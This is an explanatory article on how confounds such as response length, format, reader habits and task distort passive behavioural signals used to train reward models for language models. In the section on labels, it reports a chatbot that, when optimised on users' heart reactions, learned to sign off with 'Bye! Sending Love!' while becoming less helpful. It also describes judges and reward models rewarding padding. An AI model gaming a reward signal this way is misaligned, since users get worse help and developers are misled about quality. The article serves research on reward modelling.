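# Confounds in behavioural signals passively collected from human raters

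## Passive signals and how they enter a reward model

A passive signal is a record of a person's behaviour that a developer collects without asking the person for a judgement. When people read the output of an AI system, the developer can record how long they stay on a response, how far they scroll, which passages they look at or move the cursor over, and how long they pause before choosing. The developer can also record whether they then copy the text, edit it, ask for something else or leave. Search engines have long learned from clicks and reading times, and developers of language models now hope to use similar records to learn which responses people find good.

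Behavioural signals are hard to interpret because behaviour has many causes. A person may spend a long time on a response because it is good, but also because it is long or its layout makes it hard to follow. A confound is a factor other than quality that systematically shifts a signal, so a reward model can learn to score it as if it were quality. The harm a confound does depends on where the signal enters training.

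### From human feedback to a trained model

A large language model begins by learning to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. This makes the model fluent, but Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, note that a model with no other training can fail to meet users' expectations. Developers therefore add further stages, the best known of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, divide it into three steps:

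1. Raters give feedback, typically by looking at two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. A rater here is anyone whose behaviour or judgement a developer uses to score responses, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the score, for any prompt and response.
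3. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the rater chose, $y_l$ the one that the rater rejected, and $r$ the score. The probability of that choice is then

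$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

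A single choice shows which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. A rater who finds one response slightly better and a rater who finds it far better produce the same record. In principle, the strength of a preference would show in how often raters choose each response, but Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that in large-scale training a given comparison typically comes up only once.

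In the last step, the language model learns to produce whatever earns a high score, including features that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference.

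### Explicit feedback and passive signals

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating or a choice between two responses. The literature often contrasts it with "implicit" feedback, but papers define that term differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applies it to a heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Pressing the heart is deliberate, so it is explicit feedback, though a very light form of it. The Meta team labelled messages with a heart as 1 and messages without one as 0, although most people who left no heart had expressed no view.

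It also matters whose behaviour the developer records. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, logged the cursor movements and webcam gaze of 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to ask at least three questions about a topic, spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation and rate each answer before asking the next question. Researchers can therefore check the passive signals against a deliberate rating by the same person of the same response. But the task itself governs part of the recorded behaviour, because a paid worker who would otherwise have left after ten seconds stays.

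Ordinary users face no such rules. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for their own work. These developers' behaviour is closer to what a deployed product would collect, but nearly all of it lacks a deliberate verdict to compare it with.

### The main signals

*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) lists clicks, skipped results, dwell time and cursor movement among the available signals. For systems that write answers, it adds abandonment, changes of topic and follow-up questions. In writing and coding tools, edits and copying are also signals.

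| Signal | What it records | What developers usually take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | How long a response stays in front of the person | A longer stay means more interest or satisfaction |
| Scrolling | How far and how fast the person moves through the text | Reaching the end means that the text was worth finishing |
| Cursor movement | The position of the pointer over time | The pointer marks the passage that has the person's attention |
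| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, for how long, and whether they return | More looking means more attention, and often preference |
| Hesitation | The pause before a choice or an acceptance | A quick choice means a strong preference, a slow one a weak preference |
| Edits | What the person keeps, changes or deletes | Text that survives was good; text that the person changes was not |
| Copying | Whether the person copies the response | The response was useful |
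| Continuing the conversation | Whether another message follows, and what it contains | Engagement, or dissatisfaction if the message corrects or repeats the request |

Some of these interpretations conflict. Thirty seconds spent viewing a response counts in its favour as dwell time, while thirty seconds before a choice counts as doubt. In both cases, the rater may spend much of that time reading. Interpreting the delay as doubt requires measuring decision time, which is the time a rater spends choosing after reading, but a simple timer does not separate this from the rest of the interval.

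Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous signal. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A developer who rewarded long conversations there would have rewarded a good deal of frustration. Stopping is ambiguous too. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a model that scores users' reactions to treat silence, or moving on without comment, as no clear verdict.

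### Why developers want them

Passive signals are attractive mainly because they are plentiful. Chang and colleagues write that only 1 to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They take the figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a quick guide that Tuomas Lounamaa published on the blog of the company Nebuly in May 2024, so the figure is best treated as an industry estimate.

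Feedback rates in usage logs are also low, but they are shares of turns, conversations or messages, not of users. Over nine weeks in 2025, the developers in the Google study produced about 36,000 turns in 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of those turns (0.6%), spread over about 120 conversations (2%). On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. These rates can be low even if many users give feedback, because each user might vote on only one message in a hundred.

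The few votes that arrive may also be unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues argue that people who volunteer feedback tend to hold extreme opinions. In *Constraining Participation*, a 2024 survey of 526 users, 35% of those who explained why they had not voted did not know they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest. Annotators can fill the gap, but they cost money, and Han and colleagues add that those who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the product's users.

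Behavioural signals, by contrast, accumulate without anyone's effort. The Google team found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings. Behavioural signals also arrive quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards for further training. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

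### Label, strength or input

A developer can use a passive signal as the label that the reward model learns to predict, as a measure of how strong a preference was, or as an extra input from which the model predicts an explicit label. The same confound has a different effect in each case.

A passive signal can serve as the label, replacing the rater's verdict. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor that suggests completions, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. If the programmer makes other edits, or ten seconds pass without a Tab, the software reports a rejection, and these reports train the model directly. If a programmer takes eleven seconds to read a long suggestion and then accepts it, the training data still record a rejection.

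Copying has a similar problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy open conversation, however much they liked it. A reward model trained on data that labels every uncopied response as bad would learn to give conversation lower scores. The paper's ImplicitRM method tries to estimate liking and the propensity to act separately.

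A confound does the most direct damage when the signal is used as the training label, because it becomes part of what the reward model learns to predict. More data of the same kind reinforces the error, and a reward model can fit the labels well and still have it. The hearts that users gave Meta's chatbot are explicit feedback, but they served as labels in the same way and show the same problem. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from Meta's reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But hearts clustered in emotional and personal conversations, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Under heavy optimisation, the language model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them, while its helpfulness score fell.

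Labels from behaviour can still carry useful information. The DRIFT method of Wang and colleagues uses responses that drew a complaint as the rejected half of each DPO pair and has the current model write the preferred half. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares responses, DRIFT raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 37.7% to 46.6%. The length-corrected win rate rose less, from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the gain may reflect longer responses. The complaints may not have caused the extra length, since the prompt for the new responses also asked for an improvement.

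A passive signal can be used to measure how strongly a rater prefers one response, while the rater's explicit choice still decides which response won. The usual signal is response time, the whole interval from display to choice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on psychological evidence that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows, under a mathematical model of such decisions, that response times can supply information about a new rater's preferences that choices alone do not. The ResponseRank method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences. When there is only one comparison to sort, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

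When a rater's speed is used to measure the strength of a preference, a confound in speed distorts the distances between scores, though it cannot reverse a recorded choice. Those distances determine how the reward model ranks pairs that nobody compared. Suppose that a rater prefers response A to response C within five seconds, because both are short, and prefers A to response B after forty seconds, because B is long. The model then scores A far above C but only just above B, so it ranks B above C purely because B took longer to read.

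In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, training with response times matched ordinary training while using 61 to 83% of the data. Response times did not help on MultiPref, which contains real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, but using agreement between annotators there instead improved accuracy on an outside benchmark by 3 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions each worker had to answer made the timings noisier.

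The third option keeps explicit choices as the target and gives the reward model the behaviour as an additional input. Chang and colleagues did this with cursor and gaze measurements from 695 side-by-side comparisons. Models given only the text predicted the workers' choices correctly about 55% of the time, and the best model with behavioural features reached 64%. Confounds are easier to contain with this approach. If reading time merely tracks length, and the model also receives the length, as it did in this study, then training on the explicit choices is unlikely to teach the model that reading time signals anything more.

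The relation between cursor and gaze could still change after training. The cursor followed the workers' gaze closely on longer responses, because they had to move it to the text box to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. A different page layout could break that link, and the reward model would continue to apply it.

A reward model that needs behaviour as input cannot score a new response until someone has read it, a practical limit that Chang and colleagues acknowledge. For their own DPO training, they used the model's predictions on pairs that workers had already read. Those predictions became the training labels, so any confound left in them passed into the language model as a label error would.

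Lopez-Cardona and colleagues use other models to predict gaze from the text instead of recording it from readers, and they report accuracy gains of more than 10% on some preference datasets. Because predicted gaze depends only on the text, it cannot reflect an individual rater's haste or fatigue, but it also cannot reflect that rater's reaction to the response.

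## When a signal is confounded and when it is only noisy

Some influences on a passive signal average out over many readers. Others shift the signal in the same direction every time, so their effect looks more convincing as data accumulate. A simple measurement model separates the two.

### A model of one signal

Suppose that a developer records how many seconds reader $i$ keeps response $j$ on the screen. The simplest model adds up the influences on that number:

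$$S_{ij}=a+b_Q Q_j+b_L L_j+b_F F_j+u_i+e_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the signal, here dwell time. $Q_j$ is the quality of the response, or how well it serves the request, $L_j$ is its length, and $F_j$ describes its format, such as the number of headings and lists. The coefficients $b_Q$, $b_L$ and $b_F$ are the seconds that each of these adds. $u_i$ represents the reader's habits (a slow reader has a high value), $e_{ij}$ is random error, and $a$ is a baseline common to all readings. The developer wants to know $Q_j$ but observes only the dwell time and the length and format, which software can count.

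Adding the influences is a simplification. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, so the effect of length on preference depends on the task. A single value of $b_L$ would then be an average that might fit neither. Additive models are still common in practice. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry model of website users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. Length has by far the largest effect of the style features they include.

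### Noise, confounding, selection and mediation

Noise is the random error $e_{ij}$, which averages to zero for every response. A rater might take 38 seconds over an answer on Monday and 45 seconds over the same answer on Tuesday, for reasons unrelated to it.

A signal is confounded, in the broad sense, when something other than quality shifts it systematically. For example, an answer with twice as many words usually takes longer to read, even if it is no more useful. A reader's habits ($u_i$) can be either noise or a confound. If a developer assigns responses to readers at random, slow and fast readers see the same mix, and $u_i$ behaves like noise. But users of a real product write their own prompts. If slow readers also ask harder questions, the answers to hard questions get long dwell times partly because their readers are slower.

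Selection occurs when only some responses can leave a record. In ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues write a copying record as a product, $Y=Y^*\times T$. Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the response, $T$ is 1 if the user was disposed to act, and $Y$ is 1 only if both are. Three of the four combinations leave the same blank record, including the one in which a satisfied user didn't copy. Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of conversational replies, but half of the satisfied users copy the factual answers and only one in twenty copies the replies. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%, a tenfold gap even though users liked both kinds of response equally often.

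Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the four combinations are correct. They tested it on copying behaviour they simulated from explicit ratings, so it is still unknown whether that condition holds for real users.

Mediation occurs when quality affects the signal by way of something else. An answer that includes a necessary step is longer because of that step, and the extra words take time to read. In the model, length then depends partly on quality and partly on padding, $p_j$:

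$$L_j=c+dQ_j+p_j$$

If we substitute this into the first equation, each point of quality adds $b_Q$ seconds to dwell time directly and another $b_L d$ seconds through length. Padding adds $b_L p_j$ seconds unrelated to quality. A developer who subtracts the whole effect of length from dwell time removes the misleading seconds due to padding, but also the informative seconds that quality adds through length.

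### Why more data cures only noise

If $n$ people read the same response, the random part of their average dwell time has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for one reader. With a hundred readers, it falls to a tenth of $\sigma$. The term $b_L L_j$ stays the same because the response is the same length for every reader.

Suppose the time a reader spends on a response rises by 4 seconds for each point of quality and 0.2 seconds for each word, with normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 40 seconds. Response A has a quality of 6 and 100 words, so its expected time is 44 seconds above the baseline. Response B has a quality of 5 and 300 words, so its expected time is 80 seconds above the baseline. With one reader for each, the worse response, B, has the longer time in about 74% of trials. With 25 readers for each, B has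 the longer average time in more than 99.9% of trials. If length had no effect, A's expected time would be 4 seconds longer than B's, and about 2,000 readers for each response would put A ahead just as reliably.

A larger sample doesn't remove selection bias either. Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* examined how people reported their voting preference for Donald Trump, and found that self-reports from about 2.3 million people estimated his support no more accurately than a genuine random sample of about 400 would. Meng warns that when data are biased, having more of them makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

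The same problem arises when researchers examine a finished reward model. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) considers a test of whether a reward model favours positive sentiment. If the negative texts in the test set also have more typos, comparing average scores mixes the two effects "even in the infinite data limit". To separate them, researchers need data in which sentiment varies but typos don't, or an assumption about how typos affect the score.

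### Two meanings of "confound"

Statisticians use the word more narrowly, and a causal graph shows the difference. In the graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains that the graph must also include any common cause of two of its variables, even if nobody measured it. Its example is a study of heart transplants, in which the severity of a patient's disease affects both their chance of receiving a transplant and their chance of dying.

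In the graph for someone reading an AI response, the person's expertise and aims affect the prompt, which affects the quality and length of the response. The person also affects the signal directly, because people differ in how they read. Quality affects both the signal and length, since a complete answer may need more words. Padding also affects length. Length and format each affect the signal, as does random error, which has no other connection in the graph.

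In the strict sense, a confounder is typically a common cause of quality and the signal. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) define it more exactly as a variable that is fixed before the exposure (here, the quality of the response the person receives) and belongs to some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when controlled for together. They reject the traditional definition, which counts any pre-exposure variable associated with both exposure and outcome, because controlling for some of these variables creates bias.

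A reader's expertise can be a confounder in the strict sense. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and receive detailed answers full of jargon, but their work also makes them prefer detailed answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that people in general like jargon. Assigning prompts at random would remove the link between a reader's expertise and the prompt, though experts and laypeople would still have different preferences.

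Pure padding is not a confounder under the strict definition, because it lengthens a response without changing its quality. Length that results from quality isn't one either, because it isn't fixed in advance. Yet research on AI feedback regularly calls length a confounder. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "confounding factor" in reward modelling. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which ranks chat models by users' votes, applies the same phrase to length, formatting and loading time. The abstract of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists a preference for longer outputs among "confounders", but the paper's causal graph makes length a mediator between the model that wrote a response and the judge's verdict. Li and colleagues concede that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation.

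Whether to use the strict or the broad sense of "confound" depends on the question. A researcher studying whether better answers make people stay longer needs the strict sense, and should control for expertise but not for length that results from quality. A developer deciding whether dwell time can replace a quality label needs the broad sense, because padding misleads a reward model as much as a difference in expertise does. Length, format and loading time are all confounds in this sense.

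Confusing the two senses can lead to the wrong correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weaken the link between length and reward. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

### Four test cases

One way to apply the broad definition is to ask whether the signal would change if a response's length changed but its content stayed the same.

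Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and only the longer of two answers mentions that the button must be held for ten seconds. The answers differ in content as well as length, so comparing their dwell times can't show whether length itself affects the signal. That requires comparing a brief and a wordy version of the complete answer. Dwell time would probably differ between those versions, so length affects the signal here too. But here the effect favours the better answer, so dwell time ranks the original two correctly, although the size of the gap depends on how many words the step takes, not on how important it is.

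Suppose one of two answers contains the same steps as the other, plus an introduction, a restatement of the question and a closing summary that add no content. If people read the padding, dwell time rises, and a developer who uses dwell time as a label rewards the extra words.

Testing whether a judge responds to length or quality takes both padded and shortened answers, because either kind of judge would choose a complete answer over a shortened one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests five language models as judges on two sets of pairs, one that adds mostly filler to an answer and another that cuts an answer short. A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer text in both sets, while one that responds to quality should prefer the complete answer to the shortened one and give filler no credit. Claude came closest to the second pattern, choosing the complete answer 96% of the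 time and slightly disfavouring filler. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports a padded case in which GPT-4 chose a redundant answer to a simple question, contrary to human preference.

Dwell time probably fails this test when people read every word, because filler also takes time to read. Skimming would weaken the effect.

**A reader who stays because of confusion.** Two answers have 120 words each, but one explains the steps in the wrong order, and the reader goes over it three times. Length cannot explain the longer stay, so matching responses by length does not fix the problem. Poor quality has raised the signal, which makes $b_Q$ negative for this reader, while it is positive for a reader who lingers over an interesting answer. If the answer is clear and the reader merely lacks the background, the delay comes from the reader's background and is weak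 evidence about the quality of the writing.

**A short correct refusal.** A user asks a chatbot for the current balance of a bank account that it cannot access. The right answer takes one sentence, which the user reads in three seconds. Three paragraphs of apology would raise the dwell time without adding information. Length is therefore a confound here, as it is when padding earns a response undeserved credit, but in this case the response gets less credit than it deserves. Text selection also undervalues the refusal, because it contains nothing worth copying. An explicit rating may not correct the error, since a user who wanted the balance may press thumbs down on an accurate reply.

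The test requires holding content fixed, which is rarely possible. Repetition changes emphasis, and cutting words can remove a qualification or make the tone curt. Reber and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked language models to rewrite texts so that only one attribute changed. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos as well.

Some tasks come close to the ideal, such as the school mathematics questions in *One Bias After Another* (2026). Correct answers to these can be very short, while the paper's wordy versions average 477 words and are still correct. *One Bias After Another* aims to stop reward from depending on length when correctness is the same, which is a weaker goal than making a reward model ignore length altogether. Even in mathematics, a longer correct answer may teach a student more than a bare number. For advice or an essay, two people may reasonably disagree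 about whether an added paragraph is padding.

### Length and quality in lawyers' choices

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell a confounded signal from a noisy one in professional work. Fifty-one practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In 1,530 side-by-side comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer intended to be better about 67% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons.

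The researchers then reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and had the model generate a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs.

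Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part associated with length, $\ell$, and a remainder, $q$. They assume that the reversal changes only the sign of $\ell$:

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+q+\ell \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+q-\ell$$

Half of the drop, $\ell$, is 13.3 percentage points. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it. With only twelve lawyers, the 95% interval for the length share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

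The paper warns that this need not be bias. Good legal work often covers exceptions and reasons in detail, which takes space, and the new rivals may have differed from the old ones in more than length. If the longer rivals were also better, the calculation attributes part of that improvement to length. For example, if the added analysis was worth 10 percentage points, $\ell$ would be about 8 points and the length share about 41%. If the extra words made the rivals worse, the true share would be higher than 66%.

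The lawyers' choices also didn't follow the straight line that the dwell-time model assumes. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps and 66% in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

### When explicit labels are unreliable too

The lawyers' choices were deliberate judgements, the kind researchers use to check passive signals. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some judgements of this kind don't express a preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person saw the same routine reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

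Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real view and answered because the task required it. Another 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four were errors in carrying out the task, and one was a genuine but unsettled view. Because they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another.

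Inconsistent ratings are only noise if they err equally in both directions, in which case adding raters averages the errors out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the errors do not seem to cancel. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

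That doesn't prove the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Carelessness is another possible cause, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

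Imperfect labels complicate any check of a passive signal. Weak agreement between dwell time and ratings may be the fault of the ratings. Strong agreement can mislead as well, because length may affect both. Suppose that ratings $E$ depend on quality and length with coefficients $g_Q$ and $g_L$, that quality and length are unrelated, and that the other influences on the two measures are independent. The covariance between dwell time and ratings is then

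$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,E)=b_Q g_Q\operatorname{Var}(Q)+b_L g_L\operatorname{Var}(L)$$

Even if $b_Q$ were zero, so that dwell time carried no information about quality, the second term would still make dwell time rise and fall with the ratings. Comparing responses of equal length removes that term, so any remaining agreement must come from something other than length.

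## Dwell time and the length of a response

Developers who treat dwell time as a sign of interest reason that people have limited time and so leave unhelpful text sooner. This is plausible when two texts are the same length. When the lengths differ, a reader who gives up on the long text can still spend more time on it than on a short text read to the end.

### A worked example

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, well below the 300 long given in textbooks. The example rounds this to 240 words a minute, or four words a second.

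Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. One answer gives the steps in 150 words, and the user reads all of it. Another gives the same steps in 450 words, with an introduction, some history and a recap, and the user gives up halfway.

| | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 150 words | 450 words |
| Words read | 150 | 225 |
| Dwell time | about 38 seconds | about 56 seconds |
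| Dwell time per word of the answer | 0.25 seconds | 0.125 seconds |

The user abandoned the padded answer, yet its raw dwell time was almost 19 seconds longer than the short answer's. The short answer had twice as much dwell time per word.

A simple formula shows why length has so much influence. If a person reads a share $f$ of a response with $L$ words at a speed of $v$ words per second, the dwell time is

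$$T=\frac{L\,f}{v}$$

Interest affects $f$, which cannot exceed 1 in a single reading, but $L$ has no upper limit. The padded answer is three times as long as the short one, so its dwell time is longer once the user has read more than a third of it. If it were ten times as long, the user would only have to read more than a tenth. The additive model in the previous section added a fixed number of seconds for each word, whereas here the added time depends on how much of the text the person reads.

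Reading speed varies too. Brysbaert found that most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, and that people reading English as a second language are slower. The short answer therefore takes a slow reader 51 seconds and a fast reader 30. A fast reader who abandons the padded answer halfway leaves after 45 seconds. If a slow reader gets the short answer and that fast reader gets the padded one, raw dwell time happens to rank the two answers correctly.

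Many chatbots display a response gradually. A timer that starts at the first word therefore includes some of the time the model takes to write, which also grows with the length of the response.

### Where time per word fails

Dividing by length works if reading time is proportional to length and the person has a reason to read everything. Neither condition is safe.

Suppose a user reads four words per second and spends another three seconds per visit finding the start of the text and moving on at the end. Reading a ten-word answer once takes 5.5 seconds, or 0.55 seconds per word, while a 450-word answer takes about 116 seconds, or 0.26 seconds per word. The user read both in full, but the short answer scores about twice as high. A developer who replaced raw time with time per word could exchange a bias towards long responses for a bias towards very short ones.

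Rereading also inflates the score of short answers. If a user spends 30 seconds reading a 40-word answer three times because it is ambiguous, the answer scores 0.75 seconds per word, three times the score of the clear kettle answer. A compact definition that rewards careful study could get the same score.

Long answers can have the opposite problem. A user might ask for a program's keyboard shortcuts, receive a 900-word list and need only one shortcut. Brysbaert cites an estimate by the reading researcher Carver that people scan for a particular word at about 650 words a minute. At that speed, a user who finds the shortcut after 300 words leaves after 28 seconds. The list scores 0.03 seconds per word, an eighth of the kettle answer's score, even though it gave the user what they wanted.

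Reading time per word varies with the text, even when people read carefully and completely. People read fiction at about 260 words a minute, which is faster than they read non-fiction, and Brysbaert attributes the difference to the longer words in non-fiction. An answer full of long technical terms would therefore tend to take more time per word to read than a plain one. For code, tables and formulas, it isn't clear what to count as a word.

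A better benchmark is the time people usually spend on responses of similar length, which already includes ordinary skimming and the seconds spent arriving and leaving. Video recommendation researchers have developed this idea in detail. But it can only help if dwell time is still related to usefulness after controlling for length, and the evidence on that from studies of web users is conflicting.

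### What studies of reading found

Early evidence from Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, was encouraging. In *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, Oard and Kim describe a 1994 study by Morita and Shinoda in which eight people read Usenet messages over six weeks. The time participants spent on a message correlated strongly with how highly they rated it. Morita and Shinoda then simulated a message filter. When they treated every message a person had read for more than 20 seconds as relevant, the filter worked better than when they used the person's own ratings.

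*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reports a larger trial, in which 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings of Usenet articles over seven weeks. Volunteers who spent a long time on an article were more likely to rate it highly. According to Oard and Kim, recommendations based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings.

Usenet, however, was a favourable setting for testing dwell time. Konstan and colleagues report that users typically considered only 5 to 30% of the articles in a newsgroup desirable and needed a few seconds to dismiss an unwanted one. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the contrast between articles that people read and articles that they dismissed. People who have just asked a chatbot a question will usually read at least some of the answer. Ranking answers by dwell time is harder because it depends on differences among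 texts that people did read.

In *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction* (2001), Kelly and Belkin looked for the same effect in document search. They analysed the first six participants in a larger experiment, who opened 561 documents while looking for material on assigned topics. They counted a document as relevant if the participant saved it. Participants spent an average of 27.6 seconds on relevant documents and 25.6 seconds on the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most common reading time was about ten seconds for both kinds.

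Six people are too few to rule out a small effect. If we treat the documents as independent, the published figures are compatible with people spending anywhere from about 2 seconds less to 6 seconds more on relevant documents. But reading times within each group had a standard deviation of about 25 seconds, so even if the difference were 6 seconds, we could infer little about any one document's relevance from its reading time.

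The most detailed of these studies is Kelly and Belkin's *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004). They gave laptops to seven doctoral students and logged their activity for fourteen weeks. Each week the students assigned some of the pages they had viewed to tasks, such as shopping or writing a dissertation, and scored each page's usefulness for its task from 1 to 7, for a total of 4,845 pages. Display time was significantly related to usefulness for only one of the seven students, whose display times differed significantly between pages scored 1 and pages scored 6 or 7.

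The null result has several possible causes besides a true lack of connection. The students' average scores ranged from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7, which left relatively few useless pages for comparison. They also gave their scores at weekly sessions, sometimes days after reading the page. Kelly and Belkin didn't adjust for page length, so differences in length could have hidden a weak relation between dwell time and usefulness.

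The logging software also failed repeatedly, so Kelly and Belkin had precise display times for only 58% of the data. They tried to replace the missing times with times calculated from page requests at an intermediate server. In the 2,776 cases with both measurements, the correlation between the two was 0.013, and they discarded the server times. Dwell time calculated from the gaps between server requests may therefore not measure reading time at all.

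### Why task and familiarity matter

The Usenet and search studies gave people different tasks. Morita and Shinoda's participants only had to read and rate incoming messages, in newsgroups they had presumably joined out of interest. Participants in the 2001 search study had to write queries, then judge, save and label documents on unfamiliar topics within a time limit. Kelly and Belkin suggest that the time limit may have made people hurry through every document, and that the unfamiliar topics may have made relevant documents harder to recognise.

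The 2004 study gives more direct evidence that display time varies by task, with significant differences for five of the seven students. Only two comparisons between specific tasks were clear. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than job-search pages. People usually open news pages to read them, but when they shop or look for a job, a page is often a step towards something else, and a good page may shorten the visit.

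Kim, Oard and Romanik's study of journal articles, which Oard and Kim also describe, shows that a useful visit can be brief. Every document that participants printed was relevant, but they had spent little time on many of them before printing. Participants also typically spent longer on the abstracts of relevant articles than on relevant Usenet messages, so the 20-second threshold would not carry over to abstracts. Similarly to the participants who printed quickly, a programmer using a chatbot might copy a correct command and leave within five seconds.

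Familiarity with the topic also changes reading time. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features, Topic Knowledge, and Task Products*, a plan for an experiment with 24 participants, cites Kelly and Cool's finding that people who knew more about a topic read for less time and saved a larger share of the documents they viewed. It also cites Kelly and Belkin's proposal that familiarity changes how well reading time separates good documents from bad ones. A newcomer may have to read both kinds to tell them apart, while an expert can reject a bad document at once. The plan describes this proposal as sensible but not yet systematically verified.

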